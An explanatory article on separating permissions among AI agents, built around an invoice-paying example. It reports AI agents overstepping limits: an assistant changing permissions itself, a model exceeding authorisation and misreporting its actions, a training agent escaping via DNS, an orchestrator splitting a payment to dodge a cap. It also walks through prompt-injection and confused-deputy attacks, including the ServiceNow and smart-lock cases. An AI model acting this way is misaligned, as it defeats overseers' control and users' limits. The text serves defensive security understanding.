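# Separating permissions among AI agents and the people who oversee them

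## What does it mean for an AI agent to have a permission?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, changing a file or paying a bill. A permission is an operation that the access rules let an agent perform directly. The vocabulary for these rules comes from access control, a branch of computer security whose main ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people shared one computer and needed protection from each other's programs. Agents fit that vocabulary imperfectly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who requests a task, the component that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

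Developers can divide a task among several agents and give each one its own permissions, so that a mistake by one does less harm. But an agent may still obtain results that its own permissions rule out if another agent acts on its requests. Judging such a system therefore requires knowing both what each agent may do directly and what it can bring about through the others.

### How a language model comes to act

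A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the loop that lets it act. A program, the host, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model replies with a structured request, such as a call to a tool named "pay" with a payee and an amount. The host runs the operation and sends back the result along with the whole conversation so far. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer. The model never runs anything itself. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, but even then a program outside the model does the work. The model's context is everything it reads at a given step, including the results of earlier calls.

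When we say an agent has permission to pay, we are describing other software. The host must offer the payment tool and run the call, and the bank must accept the credential (a key or token) that the host attaches. The host may allow less than the credential does. Suppose a company's mail key allows both reading and sending, but the host offers the model only a tool for reading. The agent cannot send mail because it has no tool for sending, even though the mail server would accept the message. If someone later adds a tool for sending that uses the same key, the agent gains permission to send without any change to the key or the model.

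The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting hosts to tools and data, also leaves this responsibility with the host. According to its specification, hosts must get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this requirement.

### An invoice, a person and three agents

Ana pays the bills at a small company. She asks an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents, to pay this month's invoices. It uses two sub-agents, a reader agent that goes through Ana's mail and a payment agent that uses the bank. One invoice, from the supplier Birch Ltd, is for €420. Ana's limit is €500 per payment.

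| Party | Part in the task | Permissions | Outside its permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Requests the payments | Read her mail; pay up to €500 at a time from the company's account | Any single payment above €500 |
| Orchestrator | Divides the work | Assign tasks to the two sub-agents and receive their answers | Reading mail; using the bank |
| Reader agent | Finds the invoices | Read Ana's mail; report to the orchestrator | Sending mail; using the bank |
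| Payment agent | Pays them | Make payments through the bank | Reading mail |

Ana wants a single payment of €420 to go to Birch's real account. Nobody, whether an agent, the sender of an email or Ana herself, should be able to make a single payment above €500, pay an account that doesn't belong to a genuine supplier, or get the contents of Ana's mailbox out of the company. Her request, "Pay this month's invoices", doesn't include these limits or specify a payee or an amount. Surapani and colleagues propose recording such details in an authorization envelope, a machine-checkable record that specifies the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far an agent may delegate the task. Without one, the model infers these details.

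The €500 limit is a rule about Ana, and whether it also stops the payment agent depends on where the company puts it. The bank can attach the limit to the payment agent's credential, or a small program between the agent and the bank can refuse larger sums. Security engineers call such a program a policy enforcement point, which is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action. If the limit is only a line in the payment agent's instructions ("never pay more than €500"), the model will probably follow it, but nothing blocks a larger payment if it doesn't.

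A single agent with a mail tool and a bank tool could do the whole job and would be simpler to build, but splitting the work lets a developer give each agent only the tools, instructions and tests that its part requires. It also limits what each agent has to read. The host sends the conversation back to the model at every step, so a single agent would have a month of Ana's mail in its context when it came to pay Birch, most of it irrelevant and some of it written by strangers. A payment agent that receives only a payee, an account number and a sum has far less material that could cause a mistake. Finally, if an email misleads the reader agent, that agent at least has no bank tool.

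Splitting work among agents also has drawbacks. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials, and that each handover may shorten or lose the context of the original request. The payment agent, for example, never sees the invoice. It relies on the orchestrator's summary of the reader agent's report and has nothing to check that summary against.

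### Who is asking, and on whose behalf

When a payment request reaches the bank, the bank has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). A valid credential shows that the request came from the payment agent's host, but not that Ana wanted €420 to go to Birch. The software that companies already use for these checks was developed with people in mind. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the dominant standards, including OAuth 2.0 (which lets a person give one program access to their account with another), make specific assumptions that autonomous agents inherently violate. One seems to be that the person who approves a request is at the device that makes it, which is never true when an orchestrator works through invoices overnight on a server.

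We need the concept of a principal to say on whose behalf a request is made. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so as the unit of accountability. In systems of agents, the term covers any person, organisation or program whose permissions and responsibility matter to an access decision. Surapani and colleagues arrange these principals in five layers: the user, the organisation that deploys the agents, the orchestrator, the sub-agents, and the tools. In the example, authority starts with Ana and passes through the company and the orchestrator to the payment agent and then the bank. The company's policy may forbid things that Ana requests. Real systems may branch and merge, so the layers describe an order of authority rather than a fixed route.

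Information travels differently from authority. The reader agent opens an email containing Birch's account number, which then passes to the orchestrator, the payment agent and finally the bank. Birch holds no permission in this system, but the destination of the money comes from Birch, or from whoever wrote the email in Birch's name. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can flow. Ana's mailbox appears in both, because the reader agent needs permission to open it and anyone with Ana's address can add text to it. On their account, a decision about a tool call has to use both graphs to check whether the authority for the action exists and whether the content that led to the call should be allowed to influence it.

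The second graph matters because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The host puts Ana's request and the body of an email into the same context, and both are text. Suppose the Birch email contains an instruction to any assistant, in white letters on a white background, to report the sum as €490 and use a different account number. A model may treat the instruction as part of the invoice, or it may follow it. An ordinary forged invoice could also deceive a careful clerk, but it only supplies false facts for the task Ana set. An injected instruction can replace that task with one that uses any tool the agent has.

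### Permission and effective authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on how programs that do not trust one another can cooperate, distinguishes permission from authority, two notions that everyday talk of "access" treats as one. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the Unix file /etc/passwd, which holds a computer's list of user accounts. Another program, Bob, has permission to send messages to Alice but not to write to the file. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests to the file, then Bob can in effect write to it too. Miller says that Bob has authority over the file without permission. That authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions (Bob to Alice, Alice to the file) and Alice's behaviour, so changing either may remove it.

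An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about, directly or by getting another agent or a person to act. Miller calls this authority. Three years earlier, Miller and Shapiro had argued in *Paradigm Regained* that authority is what matters, both for letting programs cooperate and for limiting the damage they can do. Both works give informal definitions. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

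Looking up permissions is trivial. Effective authority is much harder to establish, because it depends on what every program along the way will do, and Miller regards an exact calculation as intractable. What one can calculate is a set that is certain to contain it. Write EA for the authority that a program will eventually have. Let TA be the bound that follows from the arrangement of permissions alone, on the assumption that every program passes on whatever it can, and let BA be the bound that also uses what is known about the behaviour of some of the programs. Then

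EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

An effect that lies outside BA or TA cannot happen through the system's open rules, but one that lies inside may or may not be possible. Miller does not consider hidden channels.

The reader agent may be able to cause a payment to an unknown account, even though the table of permissions gives it no access to the bank. The arrangement-only bound TA gives "maybe" because there is a path from the reader agent through the orchestrator and the payment agent to the bank. Miller calls analyses based only on such a table unsafe because they miss indirect access. Changing the answer to "no" requires knowing how something on that path behaves. An ordinary program is easier to rely on for this than the two agents. Surapani and colleagues assume throughout that language models are unreliable subjects for authorisation, and treat a model's output as an input to the decision, never as the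 decision. If a fixed check in front of the bank refuses every account that is not on the company's list of suppliers, and no agent can edit the list, then payments to unknown accounts fall outside BA whatever the models do, though BA still includes a payment of the wrong amount to Birch.

### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

A system can record permissions in two basic ways. An access-control list belongs to a resource and names the principals that may use it. For example, the bank keeps a list for the company's account, and the payment agent is on it. A capability belongs to the user of the resource. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves that whoever presents it may access the object it names. Both methods can record the same grid, with principals down the side and resources across the top. Lists store it by column and capabilities by row,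 but Miller warns that this picture leads people to overlook other differences. With a list, a request names the resource, and the system checks who is asking. In the kind of capability system that Miller and Shapiro describe, the reference that identifies a resource also carries the permission to use it.

Miller and Shapiro show the consequence with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the copying program receives two names. To open the files it has to draw on the user's own access, and since the names could have been any names, it needs access to everything the user can read or write. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command interpreter opens the two files first and hands them over already open. The program cat needs nothing else. (On ordinary systems it runs with all the user's access anyway, which is their complaint.)

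The cp command relies on ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply to every request a program makes, whoever caused the request. A payment agent with a standing bank credential works the same way. It receives the words "Birch Ltd, €420" and pays with its own credential, which would work just as well for any other payee or amount. The bank cannot tell from the request whether Ana or an email caused the payment. Such an agent can become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions for a party that was not entitled to the result. A payment agent that worked like cat would hold no standing credential and would receive, along with the task, a ticket good for one payment of €420 to Birch's account. A long-lived key to the whole account also works for whoever holds it, like a ticket, but an agent that attaches that key to every request has ambient authority again.

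### Design principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, which they offered as warnings of trouble, not as absolute rules. They considered complete mediation, the principle that every access to every object must be checked, the main foundation of a protection system. They were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permissions may have changed. A host that verifies Ana's login in the morning and then runs every tool call until evening without checking again has this weakness. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by making an authorisation decision for each tool call.

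Separation of privilege means that an action needs two keys, held by different parties, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to cause it. A bank's safe-deposit box works this way. In the invoice system, Ana's company has divided permissions among its agents, but the payment agent can still pay on its own, so the system lacks separation of privilege. To have it, the system would need a second condition for the same payment, such as a confirmation from Ana that the bank receives independently of the agents.

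Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should hold only the privileges needed for the job. It limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. A developer can work out in advance which privileges an ordinary program needs. This is harder for an agent, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. Birch may send its invoice as an attachment this month and as a link to a web page the next. A company that wants the reader agent to handle both will give it web access, and an agent that can read private mail and contact arbitrary websites has a way to send the mail out. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as an open question how to establish least privilege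 when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST still invites comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence").

An older difficulty would remain even if we could better forecast an agent's steps. Miller finds it unclear whether "least privilege" should mean least permission or least authority, and considers the difference enormous. Without web access, the reader agent comes close to least permission, since it can only read Ana's mail and report to the orchestrator. Its authority depends on the other two agents. If the orchestrator turns whatever account number the reader agent reports into a payment order, and the payment agent carries out the order, the reader agent decides where the money goes even though it has no access to the bank.

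## How can one agent obtain another agent's privileges?

The reader agent's influence over where Birch's money goes has a precedent from the 1970s. A program on a shared computer destroyed its owner's billing records because a user with no right to alter them had typed in a file name. Norm Hardy described the incident and named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Agents that send each other requests in plain language have the same weakness, and researchers have demonstrated it in test systems and in a commercial product.

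### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run) in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

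The billing file, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler held the license for SYSX, and the compiler wrote its output over the billing records.

The compiler used its own permission to write to a file that the user had named. A stricter check of the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the operating system had already identified it correctly and the compiler did have the right to write in SYSX. The operating system had no information about whom the compiler was writing for. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

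Hardy also considers whether the compiler should have checked the file name, and finds no such check that would have worked. The compiler could not refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing every name in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, which had not even been named when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written, and became unsafe when the staff granted the license. A payment agent can likewise become unsafe when its company gives it a broader bank credential, even if its model and instructions stay the same.

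Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify, for each file, whether it was using its own authority or the user's. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would now fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only resources that needed protection. Hardy concluded that the user should give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would keep a separate capability for its statistics, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

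### A formal condition, and who counts as the requester

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition for agents. Let R be the set of pairs in which the first member may access the second. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target to carry out an authenticated user's request, and

(user, target) ∉ R while (agent, target) ∈ R.

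In one example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work there, and it runs the query. The same thing can happen in the invoice system if the company has put Ana's €500 limit only in the payment agent's instructions. Ana asks for a €600 payment, and the agent makes it with a bank credential that has no limit. Ana may have forgotten her limit, and nobody needs to have deceived anyone.

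Siu and colleagues attribute the error to the agent using its own permissions instead of the user's. Using the user's permissions would have protected the salaries, but it would not have been enough for Tymshare, where the compiler had to update a statistics file on behalf of users who had no right to write to it. A payment agent has the same problem if it records each payment in a ledger that Ana cannot edit. Such a program needs its own authority for one step and the requester's for another, and a mechanism to keep the two separate.

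The condition also assumes that the requester is a logged-in user. If an email diverts Birch's payment, the logged-in user is Ana, who is allowed to pay invoices of this size, so the condition is not met. Siu and colleagues would classify this case as indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction from an unauthenticated source leads to an action that does not serve the user's objective. But we can apply their condition to each handover between agents by treating the requesting agent as the user. The reader agent is not allowed to use the bank, but the payment agent is, and it acts on the reader agent's report.

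It can be hard to tell whether an action serves the user's objective. Siu and colleagues describe a shopping agent that finds text on a recipe website telling it which payment card to use. They count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's goal, because the choice of card shouldn't come from the website. But under the corresponding clause of their formal definition, an instruction from an unauthenticated source is acceptable whenever the resulting action serves the goal, so the agent could use the card named on the website. An email giving a new account number for Birch raises the same difficulty, because Ana asked for the invoice to be paid but didn't specify which account is the right one.

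### From an email to a payment

Suppose a forged email in Birch's name contains a hidden instruction, like the one described earlier, that specifies a sum of €490 and an account number that is not Birch's. The attack could then proceed as follows.

1. The reader agent opens the email, as its permissions allow. It reports to the orchestrator that Birch has changed its bank details and needs €490 today.
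2. The orchestrator has Ana's request to pay this month's invoices. It turns the report into a task for the payment agent, with a payee, an account number and a sum.
3. The payment agent calls its bank tool. The bank accepts the credential and the amount, which is below €500, and sends the money.

No agent has exceeded its permissions. The read-only limit applies to the reader agent but not to its reports. The message to the orchestrator doesn't record that its contents came from a party that could not order a payment. Once the orchestrator has rewritten the report as a task, the payment agent cannot distinguish what Ana wanted from what a stranger added. The account number corresponds to the file name in Hardy's story, and the bank to the operating system, which confirms that the right program is making the request.

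Unlike Hardy's compiler, the agents do not follow fixed code. A model may notice that Birch's account number has changed and stop, or it may stop on one run and continue on the next. This makes the attack less reliable but also hard to rule out, because different wording or a new version of the model can change the outcome.

A false invoice with no hidden instruction can have the same result, and a filter that looks for instructions in the mail would miss it. Ana's limit caps the size of each payment but not the number of payments, so ten false invoices for €490 each would cost the company €4,900.

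### Demonstrations on working systems

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) demonstrates this kind of attack in a simulated household. A user installs a web browser application from a third-party repository, and it comes with a search agent whose only tool is Google search. The household already has a smart-lock agent with a tool that unlocks the front door. The search agent's developer has hidden an order from the user in the agent's standing instructions. When the user asks for a search, the search agent follows this order and first asks for the door to be unlocked, and the lock agent unlocks it.

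The demonstration ran on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents run like applications on an operating system and each message goes to all of them. The search agent therefore did not need to know which agent controlled the lock. Broadcasting makes it easier to find a deputy, but the attack doesn't depend on it. Ji and colleagues also report successful attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message one another individually. The attack doesn't require a malicious agent either, because text planted in a web page could mislead a benign search agent into making the same request.

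These are case studies, and Ji and colleagues give no success rates for them. They conclude that the weakness is pervasive in current multi-agent systems, which is a lot to infer from three related frameworks. What the case studies do establish is that withholding the unlocking tool from the search agent was not enough to keep the door locked. (A defence that Ji and colleagues built to track the path from agent to tool stopped the attack.)

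Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation differs from the condition given by Siu and colleagues. It covers any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, and it counts messages between agents as actions. The search agent's message to the lock agent was therefore an escalation before the door opened. The definition also covers attacks in which every agent uses only the tools it is allowed to use. However, someone has to know the smallest sufficient set, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that systems often cannot determine it in advance.

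In 2025, the security software company AppOmni found a similar problem in a commercial product. ServiceNow makes software for managing support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find and enlist one another when they cannot finish a task alone. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's. He submitted a ticket whose description contained an instruction to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.

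An administrator then started an agent whose job was to categorise tickets. That agent read the description and enlisted a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the new ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

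By default, the agents ran with the privileges of the person who had started the task, as Siu and colleagues recommend, rather than using an all-powerful account of their own. This did not help here because that person was an administrator entitled to read both tickets, while the instruction came from someone without that access. Using the requester's permissions protects against a requester who asks for too much, but does little against a third party whose text reaches an agent working for someone with more privileges.

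AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. It also describes what worked without saying how often. But ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team confirmed that the agents worked as intended and then clarified the documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it was "expected behavior" under certain default settings.

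### How often injection between agents succeeds

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, report some of the few published success rates for this kind of attack. They built a six-agent system to analyse financial documents, with an orchestrator and specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The agents' instructions told them to reject unauthorised requests. For each of 14 types of attack, the researchers prepared 50 malicious texts and revised those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as a success if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

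Four of the 14 types spread through messages between agents, and on average they succeeded in 31% of attempts.

| Attack through messages between agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A misled agent puts instructions in its answer to another agent | 36% |
| An agent's answer imitates the format of a system message | 34% |
| A long answer pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its context | 28% |
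| An agent requests work from agents outside the planned chain | 26% |

Instructions hidden in tool results, such as retrieved documents, succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks typed directly into the user's input field.

Paul and Nandy present these rates as measurements on real models, not as simulated results. They tried each attack on three models and reported only the highest result, which tends to push the rates up. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less vulnerable. The differences within the table are also too small to rank the attacks. With 50 texts each, 36% and 26% amount to 18 and 13 successes, a gap that chance could easily produce. The rates are best read as evidence that instructions to refuse are a weak defence, not as estimates of how often these attacks would succeed against systems in use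 today.

When Paul and Nandy used controls outside the model to restrict each agent's tools to its role, the success rate of attacks between agents stayed at 31%. They still report that the restriction eliminated privilege escalation, meaning that agents could no longer call tools outside their roles. These findings can both be true if the misled agents did their damage with their own tools, as when a payment agent that can use only the bank pays the wrong account.

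Another of their defences attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message. They report that it cut the rate to 2.8%, because an injected instruction cannot forge a signature. This explanation does not cover the invoice case. The reader agent wrote the report itself, so its signature on the false account number would be valid, just as the operating system correctly identified Hardy's compiler. If the defence works against an honest agent that an email has misled, the record of origin must be responsible. The paper also does not explain how it calculated the 2.8%. An average over four types of attack with 50 texts each can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so the figure must come from a different number of trials or a different calculation.

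### Routes that do not depend on a deputy

In all of these cases, the agent that held the permission carried out the action. An agent can also do more than its own permissions allow because someone gives it a credential, or because the credential it already uses covers more than the current user's rights. The bank's records may look the same in every case, but the remedies differ.

| Route | In the invoice system | What the bank can tell |
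|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The reader agent's report leads the payment agent to pay a stranger | The payment agent's credential is valid |
| Credential passed on whole | The payment agent sends its bank key to the reader agent, so that the reader can check which invoices are already paid | The payment agent's credential is valid, although the reader agent is using it |
| Shared service account | The payment agent serves Ana and a director who may pay €50,000, with one credential for both | The shared credential is valid, whoever asked |

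A bank key is usually a bearer token, so it works for whoever holds it. Once the reader agent has the key and can contact the bank, it can use the key without the payment agent's cooperation and bypass any checks in the payment agent's software. Ji and colleagues describe the equivalent on Android phones, where an app that can read Gmail credentials sends them to another app that has internet access. Hardy considered handing over all of one's authority a companion to the problem he described. A user who ran a program at Tymshare lent it all of the user's access, so a malicious program (a Trojan horse) could misuse any of it. The compiler in Hardy's problem was not malicious, and it misused its own authority on someone else's behalf.

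An agent can also gain privileges through a shared service account, without a second agent or a leaked key. The account's single credential has to cover the most privileged person it serves, so the bank cannot apply Ana's lower limit. If she asks for €5,000, the case exactly meets the condition given by Siu and colleagues. In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article, the product manager Vivek Vuppala explains that developers accept this because letting an agent borrow a shared administrator account is the quickest way to get a demonstration working. Later, the log records the service account, and nobody can reconstruct who wanted a change or whether anyone approved it. Separate credentials for each user would solve this problem, but they would not have stopped the attack on ServiceNow's ticket agents, which already ran with the rights of individual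 users.

ServiceNow also had a flaw involving a shared credential. AppOmni found that outside programs could connect to the Virtual Agent interface with one secret that was the same across the whole platform, and that the software then accepted an email address as proof of the user's identity. An outsider with the secret and a user's email address could run agents as that user, without a password or a second login step. Neither check established who was calling, because the secret was shared and email addresses are not secret. TechInformed notes that in October 2025, months before the public disclosure, ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts.

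An agent, or an intruder who controls one, may also be able to create or reconfigure a more privileged agent. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports that the researchers did this with the same flaw.

### Exceeding a limit without an attacker

None of this requires anyone to mean harm. Vuppala's team tested an assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant tried to change the permissions directly instead of filing a request. Nobody had told it to, and no document contained a hidden instruction. This is a single anecdote in an opinion article, but it shows how ordinary facts about a task can have the same effect as an attack. According to Biometric Update, an application should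 refuse such a call whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning prompted it.

The same could happen with Ana's invoices. Suppose next month's invoice from Birch is for €620, and the email says that deliveries will stop if the money does not arrive today. The bank will not accept a single payment of that size, but the orchestrator can ask the payment agent for two payments of €310, and the bank will accept both. Fraud checks would find nothing, because Birch is a genuine supplier and the debt is real. The orchestrator would still have used the payment agent to get around a rule meant to refer larger payments to someone other than Ana.

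More capable models do not necessarily become better at staying within such limits. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the company faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. The model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and a model that keeps looking for a way to finish will sometimes find one that nobody authorised. Neither article gives a rate for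 these failures, and the tests they describe covered one model's behaviour, not requests between agents. In a group of agents, though, a persistent model can also turn to the other agents when its own tools fall short.

Tests of this tendency can give conflicting results. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it has released, is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated supply chains. A model may improve on a developer's tests and still do worse in a setting they don't cover, so a good average score is weak evidence of what an agent will do with a particular set of tools and colleagues.

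Mint also describes an incident on 20 September 2026 involving a different OpenAI model, an agent in training that had no authorised internet access. The agent used a weakness in the handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

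## Why does isolating agents not fully separate what they can do?

Suppose Ana's company runs the reader agent, the orchestrator and the payment agent on three separate machines, each with its own model, memory and tools. This isolation removes direct access, so the reader agent can no longer open the payment agent's files or use its bank key. But to pay Birch its €420, the company still needs a payee, an account number and a sum to pass from the reader agent to the payment agent. The messages that carry these details can also carry an instruction towards the bank or a secret out of Ana's mailbox. Blocking all communication between the agents would prevent this, but they could then no longer pay an invoice together.

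### The confinement problem

The same difficulty arose when companies began to run each other's programs on shared machines. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can give confidential data to someone else's program and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Engineers already knew how to stop a program from opening files the customer had not shared, but Lampson was concerned with the data the program needed to do its job. He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves no evidence.

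Lampson's examples range from obvious routes, such as a file the program writes into its owner's directory, to less obvious ones. The program could encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, and another program could read the signal from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson sorted these routes into three groups, each with a counterpart in the invoice system.

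| Channel | Lampson's example | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A folder that several agents use |
| Legitimate channel | The bill | The sum and reference text of a payment, which the payee sees |
| Covert channel, not intended to carry information | The program's effect on the machine's speed | The moment at which a payment goes out |

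The payment amount alone can encode a four-digit code from one of Ana's emails, since there are 10,000 such codes and 50,000 possible payments of up to €500 in whole cents.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He called this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. A weaker rule lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. This rule causes trouble for the invoice system. If the company confines the reader agent because it has seen Ana's mail, it must also confine the orchestrator that receives the report, and then the payment agent, whose job is to contact the outside world.

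Another of Lampson's rules, masking, lets the customer determine what goes into each channel. For example, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the program's owner may accept or refuse the job. Ana's company could similarly take the €420 from its own purchase order instead of the reader agent's report, so that the agent could not choose the sum. This works only if somebody knows the right value in advance. Where closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

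That compromise may be weaker for agents than for the programs of 1973. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that even a small leak can do a lot of harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one piece of data rather than another, but a capable agent can pick out the most damaging fact. If Ana's mail reveals whether her company would accept a higher price from Birch, Birch needs only a yes or no. The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that sender and receiver already agree on which fact matters. Limits still help when the harm depends on how much information leaks, as when someone wants the whole mailbox.

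Lampson dealt only with data getting out. In a system of agents, a message can also do harm by changing what its receiver does.

### Messages that the receiver treats as instructions

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) identifies two differences between assistants built on language models and older systems that isolate programs, such as web browsers and phones. One is that a model may follow a sentence in a message, as in the forged Birch email, whereas an ordinary payment program treats everything it receives as data. The other is that an assistant's apps have to cooperate far more, mostly without the user's involvement. They need to know what other apps can do, and they often need information the user gave elsewhere. Sealing each app off would therefore prevent much of the work people want from the assistant.

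Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT, a system that keeps apps apart but lets them exchange messages in agreed formats. Each app must declare the functions it offers and the types of data they take and return, and software drops any message that doesn't match. This works well for dates, whole numbers and web addresses, but not for free text, because no one has a reliable way to detect a malicious instruction in ordinary language. IsolateGPT asks the user about free-text messages.

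In the invoice system, a format that accepts only a listed supplier's name, an account number and a sum could not carry a hidden instruction. It would still accept a stranger's account number, because that has the same format as Birch's. Preventing this requires a stricter design that also limits who may choose each value.

### Shared stores

Agents can also influence one another without sending messages. If the reader agent saves suppliers' bank details in a file and the payment agent looks them up there, a false account number from a June email may redirect a payment in July, after the task that introduced it has ended. Nothing unusual would appear in a log of messages between the agents. Shared memories, working folders and services that store software packages can also carry influence between agents, even if their designers never thought of them as communication channels.

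*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use such a store without knowing that they shared it. In each trial, four agents had short arithmetic tasks, and two of them each held half of the same problem. For example, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the other the digits of 659838 (39). Both then had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, although neither had the other's number. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and mentioned no other agents.

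With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when another researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. When each agent had a private store with the same tools, they never did. The instructions also mattered. Agents running GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 trials when their instructions included a sentence about checking the workspace again before answering, but in only 1 of 50 without it.

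The agents looked in what they took to be their own notes and used what they found. This doesn't show that they meant to communicate, but it is enough to defeat a separation that relies on agents not knowing about each other. In the same experiment, two agents with unrelated tasks accidentally saved their results under the same name, and one read back the other's number. It noticed the error and ignored the number, but a payment agent that found the wrong account number under "Birch" might have no way to notice.

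Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a similar case outside such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be separate communicated through a shared internal service.

### Permissions that are harmful together

Even if every message is accurate and every store is private, two agents can have permissions that are harmful only in combination. The reader agent can read private mail but can't send anything outside the company. Suppose the company adds a notification agent that emails suppliers when their money is on its way. It can write to any address but can't open the mailbox. A reviewer who looked at each agent alone would approve both. But the orchestrator receives reports from the reader agent and gives tasks to the notification agent, so the group can read Ana's mail and send it to a stranger.

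In terms of permissions, let P(a) be the set of operations that agent a may perform. Isolation can ensure that no single P(a) contains both "read private mail" and "send outside the company". What matters for a leak is the union of these sets across all agents that can pass information to one another:

{read private mail, send outside the company} ⊆ P(reader) ∪ P(notifier).

The union shows only that a leak is possible, as does Miller's bound from the arrangement of permissions. The number of combinations to check also grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs and ten form 45, before counting harmful combinations of three or more. A person can also complete a harmful combination, for instance if Ana forwards an agent's report to someone outside the company.

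Permissions that aren't obviously for sending data can still be used to send it. For example, an agent that can write to a web page, a public table or a payment's reference text can use any of them to get data out.

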